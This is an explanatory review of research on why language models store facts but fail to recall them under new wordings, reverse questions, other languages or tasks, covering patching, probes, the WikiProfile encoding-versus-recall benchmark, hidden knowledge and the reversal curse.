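# Why knowledge in pre-trained language models fails to transfer to unfamiliar inputs

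## How language models store facts, and what makes an input unfamiliar

A large language model is a neural network that generates text by repeatedly predicting the next small piece. It learns to do this by training on a vast body of writing, and it learns facts in the process. For example, it can answer that the capital of France is Paris without any reference material in the prompt. Training adjusts the numbers in the network, often billions of them, which are called weights or parameters. Knowledge that the model can draw from its weights alone is usually called *parametric knowledge*.

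Parametric knowledge is less dependable than the Paris example suggests. *Empty Shelves or Lost Keys?* (Calderon, Ben-David et al., 2026) gives the example of the rock band Oasis, which played its first gig at the Boardwalk club. A model may answer correctly when asked where Oasis played its first gig, but fail when asked which band played its first gig at the Boardwalk. Both questions concern the same fact, but only the first follows the order in which the fact probably appeared in the training data.

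### The training loss

A model reads text as a sequence of *tokens*, which are words or fragments of words. At each position it assigns a probability to every token in its vocabulary, and training nudges the weights so that the token that really came next becomes more probable. For a text of $T$ tokens $x_1, \dots, x_T$ and a model with weights $\theta$, training minimises the loss

$$\mathcal{L}(\theta) = -\sum_{t=1}^{T} \log p_\theta(x_t \mid x_1, \dots, x_{t-1}).$$

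Every term scores one prediction: how probable the model made token $x_t$, given only the tokens before it.

If each word counts as one token, the loss on the sentence "Oasis played its first gig at the Boardwalk club" is a sum of nine terms, one for each word's conditional probability. A training step on the sentence raises those nine probabilities, and the loss includes no others.

| Text so far | Next word | Does the sentence train this prediction? |
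|---|---|---|
| Oasis played its first gig at the | Boardwalk | Yes |
| Oasis played its first gig at the Boardwalk | club | Yes |
| Oasis first performed live at the | Boardwalk | No |
| The band that played its first gig at the Boardwalk club was | Oasis | No |
| Oasis a donné son premier concert au | Boardwalk | No |

A "No" here means that the loss has no term for the prediction, but the prediction can still change. The model uses the same weights in every context, so a training step on one sentence also shifts its output on others. For example, the step will often improve the prediction after "Oasis first performed live at the", because that prompt is close to the training sentence. A model's use of a fact outside the exact contexts of its training text depends entirely on this indirect effect.

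Learning a fact in one direction rarely helps a language model recall it in the other. In theory, the full joint distribution over sentences could be used to calculate the probability of "Oasis" given "Boardwalk" as easily as the reverse. *The Factorization Curse* (2024) explains why a language model does not automatically gain this ability. The joint probability of a text equals a product of conditional probabilities taken in any order, but training fits only the left-to-right product, and a network can fit that one well while giving wrong probabilities in another order. A reverse question needs "Boardwalk club" to come before "Oasis", with the words inside each name still in their usual sequence, which differs from simple right-to-left order.

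*Towards a Theoretical Understanding of the 'Reversal Curse' via Training Dynamics* (2024) traces the same asymmetry to the weights of a much simplified model. In that model, the weight $Y_{A,B}$ sets how strongly token $A$ in the context predicts token $B$ as the next one. Training on texts where $A$ precedes $B$ raises $Y_{A,B}$ but not $Y_{B,A}$, which is a separate entry in the table of weights. Real models have no such table, and a real corpus may well contain other sentences that name the club first, each of which trains the missing prediction. If it contains none, the model will probably show the failure that researchers call the *reversal curse*.

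*Pre-training* is the first and largest stage of training, in which a model minimises this loss over a huge corpus. *Fine-tuning* continues the training on a smaller, chosen dataset, such as questions paired with good answers. Both stages change the weights, whereas *in-context learning* leaves them unchanged and has the model answer using facts or worked examples that the user puts in the prompt. *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners* (2020) distinguishes *zero-shot* use, where the prompt contains only an instruction, from *few-shot* use, where it also contains a few demonstrations.

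*Foundations of Large Language Models* (2025) describes in-context learning as a way to activate what a model learned in pre-training. That description fits prompts that demonstrate a task. But when a prompt states the fact itself, as the Oasis sentence does, the model can copy the answer, so a correct answer reveals little about its parametric knowledge.

### Hidden states, patching and probes

Nearly all current language models are transformers. A transformer turns each token into a vector (a list of numbers) and passes the vectors through a stack of layers, typically a few dozen. The vector for token $i$ after layer $\ell$ is a *hidden state*, $h_i^{\ell}$, and each layer adds two updates to it:

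$$h_i^{\ell} = h_i^{\ell-1} + a_i^{\ell} + m_i^{\ell}.$$

The update $a_i^{\ell}$ comes from *attention*, which gathers information from the hidden states of the token itself and of earlier tokens. The update $m_i^{\ell}$ comes from a small feed-forward network, the *MLP*, which processes each position separately. Information therefore moves between tokens only through attention, and only from earlier tokens to later ones. After the last layer, the model converts the hidden state at the final token into probabilities for the next token.

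To find out what a particular hidden state contributes, researchers overwrite it, a method called *patching*. *PatchLens* (2026) illustrates this with three runs. The model first processes "The Eiffel Tower is in", which leads to "Paris", and the researcher saves its hidden states. It then processes "The Colosseum is in", which leads to "Rome". In the third run, it processes the Colosseum prompt again, but the researcher replaces the hidden state at one layer and one token with its counterpart from the Eiffel run. If the answer moves towards "Paris", that state was enough to carry the difference between the two prompts. If the answer stays at "Rome", the relevant information was somewhere else. *How to use and interpret activation patching* (Heimersheim and Nanda, 2024) lists causal tracing, interchange intervention and resample ablation as other names for the technique.

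A *probe* is a small classifier that researchers train to read some property from a model's hidden states or other internal activity, without changing the model's computation. In *Tracing Relational Knowledge Recall in Large Language Models*, Popovič and Färber (2026) trained probes to identify the relation between two people or things, such as parent and child, from the model's activity just before it wrote the second name. With five relations to choose from and five examples of each, the probes were right up to 91% of the time, compared with 20% for guessing.

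A good probe score shows that information can be read from a model's activity, but showing that the model *uses* it requires an intervention such as patching. *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (2025) warns that a probe can succeed on activity with no causal connection to the model's output. The probe may also have learned the task itself. *Probing Classifiers* (Belinkov, 2021) reviews control tasks that a probe can solve only by memorising, and flexible probes often do well on them. A bad score is also weak evidence that the information is absent, because, as *Excess Separability* (2026) points out, the failure of a linear probe shows only that no linear readout works at the chosen point in the network.

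### The standard account of recall

The usual picture of how a transformer recalls a fact comes mainly from two studies of GPT-style models. In *Locating and Editing Factual Associations in GPT*, Meng, Bau and colleagues (2022) gave GPT-2 XL, a 1.5-billion-parameter model, prompts such as "The Space Needle is in downtown", where the answer is Seattle. They ran each prompt again with random noise added to the vectors of the subject's name, then restored single hidden states to their clean values to see which ones recovered the answer. Over 1,000 facts, the noise lowered the probability of the right answer by 18.6 percentage points on average. Restoring one state, at the last token of the subject's name in layer 15, recovered 8.7 of those points. At that token, the MLPs had a much larger effect than attention, peaking at 6.6 points compared with 1.6.

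Meng and colleagues concluded that MLPs in the middle layers act as a memory, with the subject as the key and its properties as the stored values. They supported this by changing the weights of one such MLP so that the model gave a false location for the Space Needle.

In *Dissecting Recall of Factual Associations in Auto-Regressive Language Models*, Geva, Bastings and colleagues (2023) studied how the answer gets from the subject to the end of the prompt. They blocked attention from the last token to chosen earlier tokens, a few layers at a time, in GPT-2 and the 6-billion-parameter GPT-J. Blocking the subject's tokens in the middle and upper layers cut the probability of the answer by up to 60%. Blocking the other words, which specify what to recall about the subject, cut it by 35–45%, with the drop occurring when earlier layers were blocked.

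The researchers also translated the hidden state at the subject's last token into its highest-scoring vocabulary words. For "Iron Man", these included Marvel, Avenger, armor and Stark, although the prompt was not specifically about any of them. In the upper layers, nearly half of the top 50 words were ones that Wikipedia uses about the subject. Cancelling the updates from early MLPs reduced that share by about 88%, while cancelling attention updates reduced it by less than 30%. The model selects the answer later, and in 68% of the GPT-2 queries, at least one attention update to the last token had the final answer as its top word.

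On this account, a model would complete "Oasis played its first gig at the" in three steps. Early and middle layers add many attributes of the band to the representation of the token "Oasis". The words "first gig at the" determine which kind of attribute is needed at the last token. Attention in later layers then extracts "Boardwalk" from the "Oasis" representation. If this is right, it also suggests why the reverse question is hard. The model then adds attributes to the representation of "Boardwalk", but training on the original sentence did not make Oasis one of them.

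Geva and colleagues analysed only queries that the models answered correctly, so applying their account to failures is an inference. They also note that the translation into vocabulary words is approximate, especially in early layers.

Newer models may not all store facts in the same place. Choe, Cho and colleagues (2025) compared 17 models in *Do All Autoregressive Transformers Remember Facts the Same Way?* and confirmed the role of early MLPs in GPT-style models. In Qwen-based models, the earliest attention layers contributed more. However, cutting those layers out of the restored run barely reduced the effect at first, and the finding rests partly on a stronger intervention they tried afterwards.

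For each of 2,000 facts per model, Hochman, Shapira and Goldberg (2026), in *Factual Retrieval in LLMs Is a Redundant, Distributed and Non-Contiguous Process*, searched for a set of layers that is sufficient to process the subject and from which no layer can be removed. The subject's state was ready early, as the standard account predicts, on average by about layer 5 of 32 in Llama 3.1 8B and layer 8 of 36 in Qwen3 8B. But this usually took several layers, and for more than 80% of the facts they also found a different set, reaching deeper into the network, that worked. They call the view that facts sit in specific MLP layers "simplistic and misleading", though they leave open whether a model uses the backup routes in normal operation. The standard account's order of events has held up better than its idea that facts have a storage location.

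Recall also requires the prompt to select the right fact, and a hidden state may help select it without containing the answer. In *From Parameters to Answers*, Wei, Fang and colleagues (2026) tried to separate these two roles using questions such as "Which continent is Kenya located in?". They compared the hidden states for Kenya and China, removed the part that tracked the continent, and kept the remainder as a marker of which country the question was about. Flipping that marker at certain layers of a Qwen model changed both the answer and the continent information that formed in later layers. Llama showed no comparable range of layers in a related test with two countries in one prompt, so the mechanism may not be general. Where it does operate, a model could have a fact in its weights and still fail to recall it because the question doesn't direct the computation to that fact.

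### Four ways an input can be unfamiliar

A *distribution shift* is a systematic difference between a model's training inputs and its test inputs, and the shifted test inputs are called *out-of-distribution*. A question about a fact can differ from the training inputs in wording, the direction or combination of facts, language, or task.

**Wording.** *Learning a Fact Is Not Learning How to Retrieve It* (Jang, Kim and Lee, 2026) taught small models the capitals of fictional countries, always in the form "The capital of X is Y." After "The capital of X is", a model with 410 million parameters gave the right capital 99.5% of the time. After "- Capital of X:", it never gave the right capital, even with four times as much training. The facts were still in the weights. When the researchers patched in the hidden state that the familiar wording produces just before the answer, accuracy on the unfamiliar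 wording rose from zero to 96.3%.

Accuracy depended on how the prompt ended. Across sixteen wordings, it rose from 2% to 97% as the number of closing words shared with the training sentence went from one to four. Another copy of the model, trained earlier on other capitals in five formats, scored 97.7% on the list wording after the same training on the new facts.

Calderon and colleagues found no such effect in 13 models, including GPT-5 and Gemini 3. They compared questions that stay close to Wikipedia's phrasing with natural rewordings, and none of 104 statistical tests showed a significant effect. The two results are compatible because large commercial models have been trained on questions in every common format, and both of Calderon's phrasings were ordinary questions. Jang's models were trained on each new fact in a single form and then tested in a format that was new to them. Wording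 is probably a serious obstacle mainly under conditions like Jang's, which are fairly common when someone fine-tunes a model on a small set of documents.

**Direction or combination.** If the training text says that Oasis first played at the Boardwalk, a *forward question* asks for the entity named second (where did Oasis first play?), and a *reverse question* asks for the one named first. A *two-hop question* combines two facts, such as "In which city is the club where Oasis played its first gig?" Here the Boardwalk is the *bridge entity*, which connects the two facts but isn't named in the question. Both facts may appear many times in the training text without ever appearing together.

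**Language.** An English sentence about Oasis trains the model to predict English words in English contexts. A French question about the band shares little with that sentence except the proper names, and in a Japanese question even the names may be in a different script. Transfer then depends on whether the model's hidden states for the two languages are similar in the respects it uses to recall the fact.

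A familiar fact may be needed for an unfamiliar task. A model that completes the Oasis sentence might still overlook a wrong venue when it proofreads a concert history. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) counts prompts, formats, scoring rules and judges as parts of the distribution that a benchmark defines. On that view, a stricter marking scheme is a distribution shift even if every question stays the same.

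These shifts often occur together. A reverse question in Japanese changes the wording, the direction and the language at once, so if a model fails on it, we can't tell which change caused the failure. Finding the cause requires test questions that change one thing at a time.

### Why "out-of-distribution" is hard to define

All of this assumes that someone knows what the model trained on. *LMD3* (2024) treats text taken directly from the training corpus as in-distribution and everything else as out-of-distribution. This definition is clear, but almost everything a user types would count as out-of-distribution. A question that differs from a training sentence by one word would be in the same class as a question in a language the model has barely seen.

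Researchers who build the corpus themselves can define unfamiliar inputs more precisely. In *Facts in Stats* (2025), each training sequence pairs a fact with a template, and the out-of-distribution tests use exactly the pairs left out of training. *At the Edge of Understanding* (2026) uses a model trained from scratch on TinyStories, a collection of simple stories written by GPT-4, and then inserts typing errors, which such a model should almost never have encountered. This precision is possible because the models are small and their training text is artificial, so it is unclear how far the results carry over to commercial models.

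For commercial models the corpus can run to trillions of tokens, and developers rarely disclose it. Shi, Ajith and colleagues (2023), in *Detecting Pretraining Data from Large Language Models*, made a research problem of the most basic question, namely whether a given text was in the training data at all, with only the model's outputs to go on. *From Approximation to Emergence* describes the pre-training corpus as a weighted mixture of sources,

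$$P_{\text{pre}} = \sum_{j=1}^{M} \alpha_j P_j,$$

where outsiders usually know neither the sources $P_j$ nor their shares $\alpha_j$. A model can then look robust simply because a benchmark resembles something in the mixture.

Fine-tuning complicates the comparison further. If a team fine-tunes a model on film reviews and tests it on restaurant reviews, the drop in performance may be small because the model read millions of restaurant reviews in pre-training. *A Survey on Evaluation of Out-of-Distribution Generalization* (2024) makes the general point that a drop in performance may reflect the gap between the test data and *all* the data the model has seen. Yet most of the studies reviewed in *State-of-the-art generalisation research in NLP* (2022) compared a fine-tuning set with a test set, and far fewer examined shifts from the pre-training data.

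Two workarounds are common in research on facts. One is to invent the facts, as Jang and colleagues did, so that the experimenter controls every sentence that mentions them. Calderon and colleagues instead start from Wikipedia, which developers very likely include in training, and use the order of names in the article to decide which question counts as reverse. This works on closed models, but the labels are somewhat uncertain. For example, a fan site that names the Boardwalk first would make the "reverse" question a forward one for any model trained on that site.

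## Telling a fact the model lacks from one it cannot reach

When a model answers a factual question wrongly, it may never have stored the fact, or it may have stored it but failed to retrieve it for that question. The wrong answer looks the same in both cases, but the fixes differ. A missing fact has to come from further training or text in the prompt, whereas a stored fact may need only a better-worded question or some written reasoning before the answer.

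### Early tests of factual knowledge

Researchers first measured what models know with fill-in-the-blank sentences, such as "Dante was born in ___". In *Language Models as Knowledge Bases?*, Petroni, Rocktäschel and colleagues (2019) introduced a test of this kind called LAMA, which measures how highly a model ranks the right word against every other word in a fixed vocabulary. They assumed that models which rank the right words highly have more factual knowledge.

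A model may fail on the LAMA test's wording of a fact but succeed on another wording, so *How to Query Language Models?* (2021) treats a LAMA score as only a lower bound on what the model knows. Jiang and colleagues had already raised the scores of BERT, an early Google model, by querying it with more varied prompts.

The score can also be too high. In *Negated and Misprimed Probes for Pretrained Language Models*, Kassner and Schütze (2019) added a negation to the statements or put a misleading word in front, as in "Talk? Birds can ___". A model that relied on the fact would change its answer after a negation and ignore the misleading word. A 2021 review, *Relational World Knowledge Representation in Contextual Language Models*, reports that BERT did badly on both kinds of prompt and cites evidence that it guessed some answers from superficial cues in the wording.

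### Ten questions for every fact

One response to one prompt is therefore poor evidence about a fact. Calderon and colleagues ask ten questions about each fact and collect eight answers to every question. Their benchmark, WikiProfile, contains 2,150 facts from Wikipedia, including this one about the Scottish band Love and Money:

| What it tests | Prompt | Correct answer |
|---|---|---|
| Encoding | The article's opening, cut off at "along with bassist" | Bobby Paterson |
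| Encoding | The same opening, ending in a question about the bassist's name | Bobby Paterson |
| Recall, forward (two phrasings) | Which bassist formed Love and Money with three ex-members of Friends Again? | Bobby Paterson |
| Recall, reverse (two phrasings) | Which band did Bobby Paterson form with three ex-members of Friends Again? | Love and Money |

The remaining four questions are multiple-choice versions of the recall questions.

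Another language model marks the answers. If it marks $c_q$ answers to question $q$ as correct and $i_q$ as incorrect, the question's grade is

$$g(q) = \frac{c_q}{c_q + i_q}.$$

Answers that are only partly right, or impossible to mark, do not count. The model *encodes* a fact $f$ if it gets a grade above one half on at least one of the two encoding tasks, $\mathcal{E}_f$:

$$\exists\, q \in \mathcal{E}_f : \; g(q) > 0.5.$$

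It *knows* the fact if it gets a grade above one half on all four recall questions, $Q_f$:

$$\forall\, q \in Q_f : \; g(q) > 0.5.$$

The encoding tasks imitate training by giving the model about 100 words of the article, stopping just before the answer, so the model has the cues that surrounded the fact during training. The recall questions remove most of those cues. They also require the model to answer consistently across phrasings and directions, a requirement that Calderon and colleagues trace to earlier work, including a 2021 study by Elazar and colleagues.

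Models either give an *immediate answer* to the recall questions or first write out their reasoning, called a *chain of thought*. The encoding tasks allow no chain of thought, because a model could use it to infer a fact it had not stored. Together, the encoding and recall results sort facts into five profiles. The table gives the percentage of facts in each profile for five of the 13 models, including two from Gemma 3, Google's family of open models.

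| Profile | Gemini 3 Pro | GPT-5 | GPT-5.2 | Gemma 3 27B | Gemma 3 1B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Encoded, known in immediate answers | 72.2 | 61.6 | 56.6 | 36.2 | 0.9 |
| Encoded, known only with a chain of thought | 14.9 | 21.5 | 17.9 | 8.6 | 0.5 |
| Encoded, not known either way | 10.9 | 12.2 | 17.6 | 31.6 | 13.0 |
| Not encoded, but known with a chain of thought | 0.3 | 0.8 | 1.0 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
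| Not encoded, not known | 1.6 | 4.0 | 6.8 | 23.1 | 85.2 |

Calderon and colleagues claim that frontier models encode 95–98% of the facts but fail to recall roughly a quarter to a third of them in immediate answers. GPT-5.2 is an exception, encoding 92.1%. The researchers conclude that the bottleneck has moved from storing facts to retrieving them. Larger Gemma 3 models encoded far more facts, but the share they encoded and failed to recall also grew. Some of that growth is unavoidable, because a fact counts as a recall failure only if the model has encoded it.

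Recall failures were most common for rare facts and reverse questions. Gemini 3 Pro encoded 94.5% of rare facts (those from the least-viewed fifth of the Wikipedia pages) and 99.5% of popular ones (those from the most-viewed fifth). Of the facts it encoded, it recalled 63.3% of the rare ones and 84.6% of the popular ones when answering immediately.

GPT-5 recalled 82.9% of encoded facts on forward questions and 74% on reverse questions. Twelve of the 13 models did better on forward questions. In multiple choice, however, nine models did better on reverse questions, and the other four did about equally well on both. Calderon and colleagues take this to mean that the models have learned the association in both directions and fail only to produce the answer.

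The tests mentioned earlier found no phrasing effect, but they compared only overall success rates. A model could fail one phrasing of a fact and pass the other, and the tests would not detect this if failures on each phrasing were equally common across the benchmark.

Chain-of-thought reasoning helped most where immediate recall was weakest. Models trained to reason recovered 40–65% of the encoded facts they had failed to recall immediately, but less than 20% of the facts they had not encoded. GPT-5's gap between forward and reverse questions shrank from 9 points to 2, and Gemini 3 Pro's gap between popular and rare facts shrank from 21.4 points to 12.5. The Gemma 3 models, which were not trained to reason and did so only because they were prompted to, did not benefit in the same way. Those with at least 4B parameters became more likely to give at least one correct answer in eight attempts,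 but less likely to be right consistently.

### An uneven standard of success

The contrast between encoding and knowledge has a weakness, which is that the two scores follow different rules. One success in two tasks is enough for encoding, but knowledge takes four successes in four. Suppose that a model succeeds on each question with probability 0.9, independently of the others, and that the text of the article makes no difference. It would encode

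$$1 - (1 - 0.9)^2 = 99\%$$

of the facts and know

$$0.9^4 \approx 66\%.$$

GPT-5's actual scores are about 95% and 62%. The scoring rules alone could produce a gap as large as the one Calderon and colleagues report, even if context had no effect.

Questions about the same fact are not fully independent. A model that passes one phrasing will usually pass the other, and if all six questions always succeeded or failed together, the rules would create no gap. But results in the two directions seem close to independent. GPT-5 recalled 82.9% of encoded facts forward and 74% in reverse. If those results were independent, it would recall about 61% in both directions, and the actual figure works out at about 65%. Many of the facts counted as recall failures are therefore ones GPT-5 can produce in one direction. Consistent with this, Calderon and colleagues found that in the larger models, only 15–30%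 of the facts that were not known failed in both directions.

The researchers checked whether their results depend on the threshold of one half, and encoding stayed near its maximum even at 0.99. But raising the threshold only changes how often a model must be right on each question, and leaves the one-in-two and four-in-four rules unchanged.

The objection does not explain the gap between forward and reverse questions, because each direction requires two successes out of two. The encoding tasks have the same answers as the forward questions, so restricting the comparison to encoded facts could have favoured that direction. But the gap remained when the researchers included facts that the models had not encoded, and when they compared answers of the same type, such as people or places.

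The benefit of a chain of thought also holds, since it is measured on the same four questions under the same rule. Its size is harder to interpret. In the example above, raising the success rate on each question from 90% to 97% would raise the share of known facts from 66% to 89%, so a modest improvement per question can look like a large recovery. The low recovery rate for facts that were not encoded is also weaker evidence than it seems, because facts that a model cannot complete even from the article are probably harder in general.

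The multiple-choice comparison is also fair, but it may not show that models have learned the reverse association. If a question asks which band played its first gig at the Boardwalk and lists Oasis as an option, the model can recall the Boardwalk from "Oasis", which is the direction it learned. It can then pick the right band even if it can't recall the band from the club.

The difference in scoring rules most weakens the comparison between popular and rare facts, which sets a 5-point gap in encoding under the one-in-two rule against a 21-point gap in recall under the four-in-four rule. Suppose a model succeeds on 96% of questions about popular facts and 89% of questions about rare ones, whether or not it sees the article. If the questions are independent, it would know 85% of popular facts and 63% of rare ones, almost exactly Gemini 3 Pro's recall figures, but the encoding gap would be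 only about one point. Gemini 3 Pro does recall rare facts less reliably, and it can complete most of them from context. But the figures don't establish that rarity hurts recall more than it hurts encoding.

A fairer test would ask the same number of questions with and without the article and apply one rule to both. Diagnosing a single failure this way takes only sixteen queries, eight with the question alone and eight with the question after the original passage, cut off before the answer. If the passage helps, it may only have made the answer easy to guess. Calderon and colleagues screened out facts that looked guessable, and Gemma 3 1B encoded only 14% of the rest. This suggests that the passages don't make the answers obvious, though a larger model may still guess better.

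### Cues and candidate answers

A cue much smaller than a passage can also correct errors. In *On the Tip of the Tongue*, Sok, Yeom and colleagues (2026) gave 16 open models the first token of the correct answer and let them continue. In English, this corrected between a fifth and a half of each model's errors on questions whose answers had at least two tokens. The comparison scores one answer per question with the cue and one without, so it avoids the problem of unequal rules.

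However, the cue also makes guessing easier. Someone who hears that the host city of the 1900 Olympics starts with "P" can guess Paris. To control for this, Sok and colleagues also gave the model an incorrect first token that began an answer of the same type and that the model had considered about as likely as the correct one. If the cue worked only by narrowing the options, the model should be equally confident in continuing either start. The four models tested this way were more confident after the correct start in 60–67% of cases, compared with 50% expected by chance. This suggests that the models had stored some information about the answer, but the preference is modest, and guessing probably accounts for some of the corrected errors.

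That control covered only questions for which the correct answer's first token was not among those the model rated likely. In about two-fifths of two Llama models' errors, the correct first token was among the likely ones, but the model produced a different one. A fact can therefore be within reach even when the model's top answer is wrong. *Beyond Reasoning* (2026) reaches a similar conclusion from training, where reinforcing a model's own rare correct answers made those answers reliable without teaching it new facts.

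Sampling many answers is a simple way to look for facts that a model has but cannot reach. Of the errors that the cue corrected in Llama 3.1 8B, 77% were on questions that the model also got right at least once in 16 attempts with a chain of thought, compared with 59% of all its errors. Sok and colleagues treat one such success as a sign that the fact is encoded. They attribute this criterion to Calderon and colleagues, but Calderon and colleagues' encoding tasks exclude chains of thought because success might come from inference.

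### Hidden knowledge

Some facts may be stored even though the model never states them. Gekhman, Ben David and colleagues (2025), in *Inside-Out*, looked for such facts by asking how well a model *ranks* possible answers. They take a set $\Omega$ of pairs, each with a correct answer $a$ and an incorrect one $\tilde{a}$, and a score $S$ for how good each answer is. The model's knowledge for a question $q$ is the share of pairs in which the correct answer scores higher:

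$$K_q = \frac{1}{|\Omega|} \sum_{(a,\tilde{a}) \in \Omega} \mathbb{1}\left[S(q,a) > S(q,\tilde{a})\right].$$

The score can be external, such as the probability that the model generates the answer, or that it responds "True" when asked whether the answer is correct. It can also be internal, such as a linear probe's estimate, from the model's hidden states, of whether the answer is correct. Gekhman and colleagues say that a model has *hidden knowledge* if an internal score ranks answers better than every external one.

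One of their questions asks which company produces the Volvo B58, a bus. B58 is also the name of a BMW engine, and Gemma 2 9B gave "BMW" a probability of 0.76. The full correct answer, "Volvo Buses", never appeared in 1,000 samples. Yet the probe ranked "Volvo Buses" first, and ranked "Volvo" above all the wrong answers too.

The study covered about 1,700 questions and three models with 7 to 9 billion parameters. On average, the probe's ranking score was 40% higher in relative terms than the best external method's. The difference was 57% for Gemma and 14% for Llama. For 9% of the questions, the probe ranked the correct answer above every wrong one even though the model had never generated it in 1,000 attempts. A stricter count gave 7.2%.

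This is good evidence that hidden states contain information about answers that the output does not reveal, but it is less certain how many complete facts they contain. The probe was trained on labelled answers to other questions, while the external scores had no such training, so the comparison isn't quite even. The number of distinct wrong answers also matters. Among hundreds, a correct answer would almost never rank first by luck, but the Volvo question had only four, and a random ranking would put a single correct answer above all four a fifth of the time.

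A probe is also of limited practical use, because it can pick out a correct answer but cannot help the model produce one. Choosing the answer the probe scored highest from 1,000 samples raised accuracy from 21.2% to only 23.7%, because the correct answer was often missing from the samples. When the researchers added the missing answers by hand, accuracy rose to 32%.

Gekhman and colleagues used a single phrasing of each question. An answer that never appears under that phrasing might appear under another, or after the right passage. Calderon and colleagues interpret hidden knowledge in general this way. If they are right, many of these facts are reachable with a suitable prompt, and the probe only detects them earlier. Nobody has yet settled the question by running both tests on the same facts and models.

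### Why models get rare facts wrong

Before these studies, researchers usually explained errors on rare facts as a failure to store them. The main evidence came from *Large Language Models Struggle to Learn Long-Tail Knowledge* (Kandpal, Deng and colleagues, 2022), which counted the training documents that mention both the subject of a question and its answer, such as Dante and Florence. The accuracy of BLOOM, an open model with 176 billion parameters, rose from 25% on questions with about ten such documents to more than 55% on questions with about 10,000.

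To test whether the documents caused the difference, the researchers trained a model with 4.8 billion parameters twice, the second time without the documents relevant to a sample of questions. Accuracy fell sharply on questions that originally had many relevant documents. They also estimated how large a BLOOM model would need to be to match people, or a strong specialised system, on questions with fewer than 100 relevant documents. The fitted trend gave more than $10^{18}$ parameters, although the paper's introduction mentions $10^{15}$. Either figure suggests that larger models alone would not solve the problem.

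These results show that repetition matters, but not why. Extra documents may help a model store a fact, or they may present it in more wordings and orders, so that the model can reach it from more questions. Kandpal and colleagues scored one answer per question, which can't separate these explanations. The retraining experiment can't separate them either, because the model did badly on questions about rare facts with or without the documents.

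Calderon and colleagues argue that large models now store most rare facts but struggle to recall them. The uneven scoring rules exaggerate the contrast between storage and recall, so the best evidence for this claim is that Gemini 3 Pro completed 94.5% of its rare facts from context. In small models, lack of storage still looks like a large part of the problem. For the Gemma 3 models with 1, 4 and 12 billion parameters, the gap between popular and rare facts was not substantially larger in recall than in encoding, even though the scoring rules favour finding a larger gap in recall.

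The two studies also measure rarity differently. Calderon's rare facts come from Wikipedia pages with few visitors, but a training corpus may still contain many copies and paraphrases of a page that few people read. Kandpal's rarest questions have fewer than ten relevant documents.

For facts that are rare in this stricter sense, models whose training data is public provide better evidence. In *LUMOS*, Ye, Kim and colleagues (2026) searched the corpus of one such family, OLMo 2, for names that appear exactly once, and wrote four-option questions from the surrounding text. The 7-billion-parameter model answered 54% correctly and the 32-billion-parameter model 68%, while guessing would score 25%. Models thus often seem to retain usable information from a single mention, although some questions may have been answerable from general knowledge, and the search could have missed mentions under other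 names.

Ye and colleagues go further and attribute the smaller model's errors to retrieval, because a linear probe scored 84% on the same rare names. They acknowledge that the probe's score and the model's accuracy are not directly comparable, and their other results show that comparing them can mislead. In the 32-billion-parameter model, the probe scored only 72% on *common* names, although the model answered 92% of questions about them correctly. The probe's score measures how well hidden states separate correct from incorrect answers, not the percentage of facts the model has stored. As Gekhman and colleagues point out, a model can represent that an answer is wrong without representing the right one.

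Even a large model may well have failed to store a fact that its training data mentions only a few times. If the model can't continue the original passage and never produces the correct answer in repeated samples, a good probe score isn't enough to treat the fact as stored.

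## Testing facts in the reverse direction

A model can learn that Daphne Barrington directed *A Journey Through Time* and still fail to answer who directed it. Berglund, Tong and colleagues (2023) demonstrated this in *The Reversal Curse*. They had GPT-4 invent people's names and descriptions, so the facts could not have been in any model's earlier training data. The name came before the description in 30 facts and after it in another 30. The researchers wrote 30 paraphrases of each fact, keeping the same order, fine-tuned GPT-3 on them, and then asked questions in both directions. The table shows the percentage of correct answers from the largest version, which has 175 billion parameters.

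| Order in training | Name given, description wanted | Description given, name wanted |
|---|---|---|
| Name first | 50.0 | 0.0 |
| Description first | 0.1 | 96.7 |

Descriptions are harder to reproduce word for word than names, so the fair comparison is within each column, where all the answers are of the same type.

A model could score zero even if training had made the right name more likely, but not likely enough to be the model's answer. Berglund and colleagues therefore compared the probability of the right name with that of a random name from the same dataset. They found no significant difference in twelve training runs across four model sizes. Results did not improve when they changed the training settings, enlarged the dataset, rewrote the facts as questions and answers, or added other facts in both orders. The models have the necessary logic, since they can reverse a statement that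 appears in the prompt.

The same study also tested GPT-4 on facts about real people. The model could name a celebrity's parent 79% of the time, but when given the parent's name, it identified the celebrity child only 33% of the time, even with ten attempts per question. For example, it could name Mary Lee Pfeiffer as Tom Cruise's mother but could not name Tom Cruise as her son. The second percentage covers only pairs for which GPT-4 had already named the parent, so the gap for those pairs is larger than the difference between the two percentages.

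This is weaker evidence than the test with fictitious facts. The parents' names are much rarer than the celebrities', and GPT-4 may have learned to avoid questions about private individuals. Llama-1 base models, which had no such training, showed the same gap, so reluctance to answer probably isn't the whole explanation. Nobody outside the companies knows in which direction the training data stated these facts.

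### Why a training step works in one direction

Suppose a model trains on "Daphne Barrington directed *A Journey Through Time*". When it reaches "directed", it predicts the title using the hidden state it has built for "Daphne Barrington". If it gives the title a low probability, the gradient changes the weights that produce and use this hidden state, so that it comes to carry information about the title.

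The model also builds hidden states for the words of the title, but these affect the loss only through predictions of later words, such as the rest of the title. The model doesn't have to predict "Daphne Barrington" after the title in this sentence, so training on it doesn't push the title's hidden states to carry information about her. Berglund and colleagues call the gradient update "myopic" for this reason.

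The reverse prediction can still change indirectly, because the two directions share weights. Write $A$ for the name and $B$ for the title. A small training step of size $\eta$ on the forward sentence changes the reverse prediction by approximately

$$\Delta \log p(A \mid B) \approx \eta \, \nabla \log p(B \mid A) \cdot \nabla \log p(A \mid B).$$

The product on the right is positive if similar changes to the same weights raise both probabilities. The simplified model in *Towards a Theoretical Understanding of the 'Reversal Curse' via Training Dynamics* has no such overlap, and the failure also appeared in the paper's experiments with different vocabulary sizes, numbers of layers and name lengths. The product may not be exactly zero in a full-sized network, but Berglund's comparison with random names suggests it is usually too small to detect.

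### Inverse search and other uses of a fact

Models trained from scratch fail in the same way, so fine-tuning is not the cause. *Physics of Language Models* (Allen-Zhu and Li, 2023) trained models on biographies of 100,000 invented people. Each biography opened with the person's name and gave six attributes, such as birth date, university and employer. The study also trained the models on reverse questions about half of the people, to make the format familiar, and tested them on the other half.

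Accuracy was close to zero even when the question supplied all six attributes and asked only for a first name. Models 5.5 times larger, with 50 times more data, did no better. Accuracy improved only when the biographies gave some attributes before the first mention of the name.

In one version of the data, every sentence began with the full name and the sentences came in random order, so a birth date often preceded a later mention of the name. The models still failed the reverse test, probably because they could copy the name from an earlier sentence and never had to recall it from the date. If so, an article that names its subject in the opening line provides little reverse training, however often it repeats the name.

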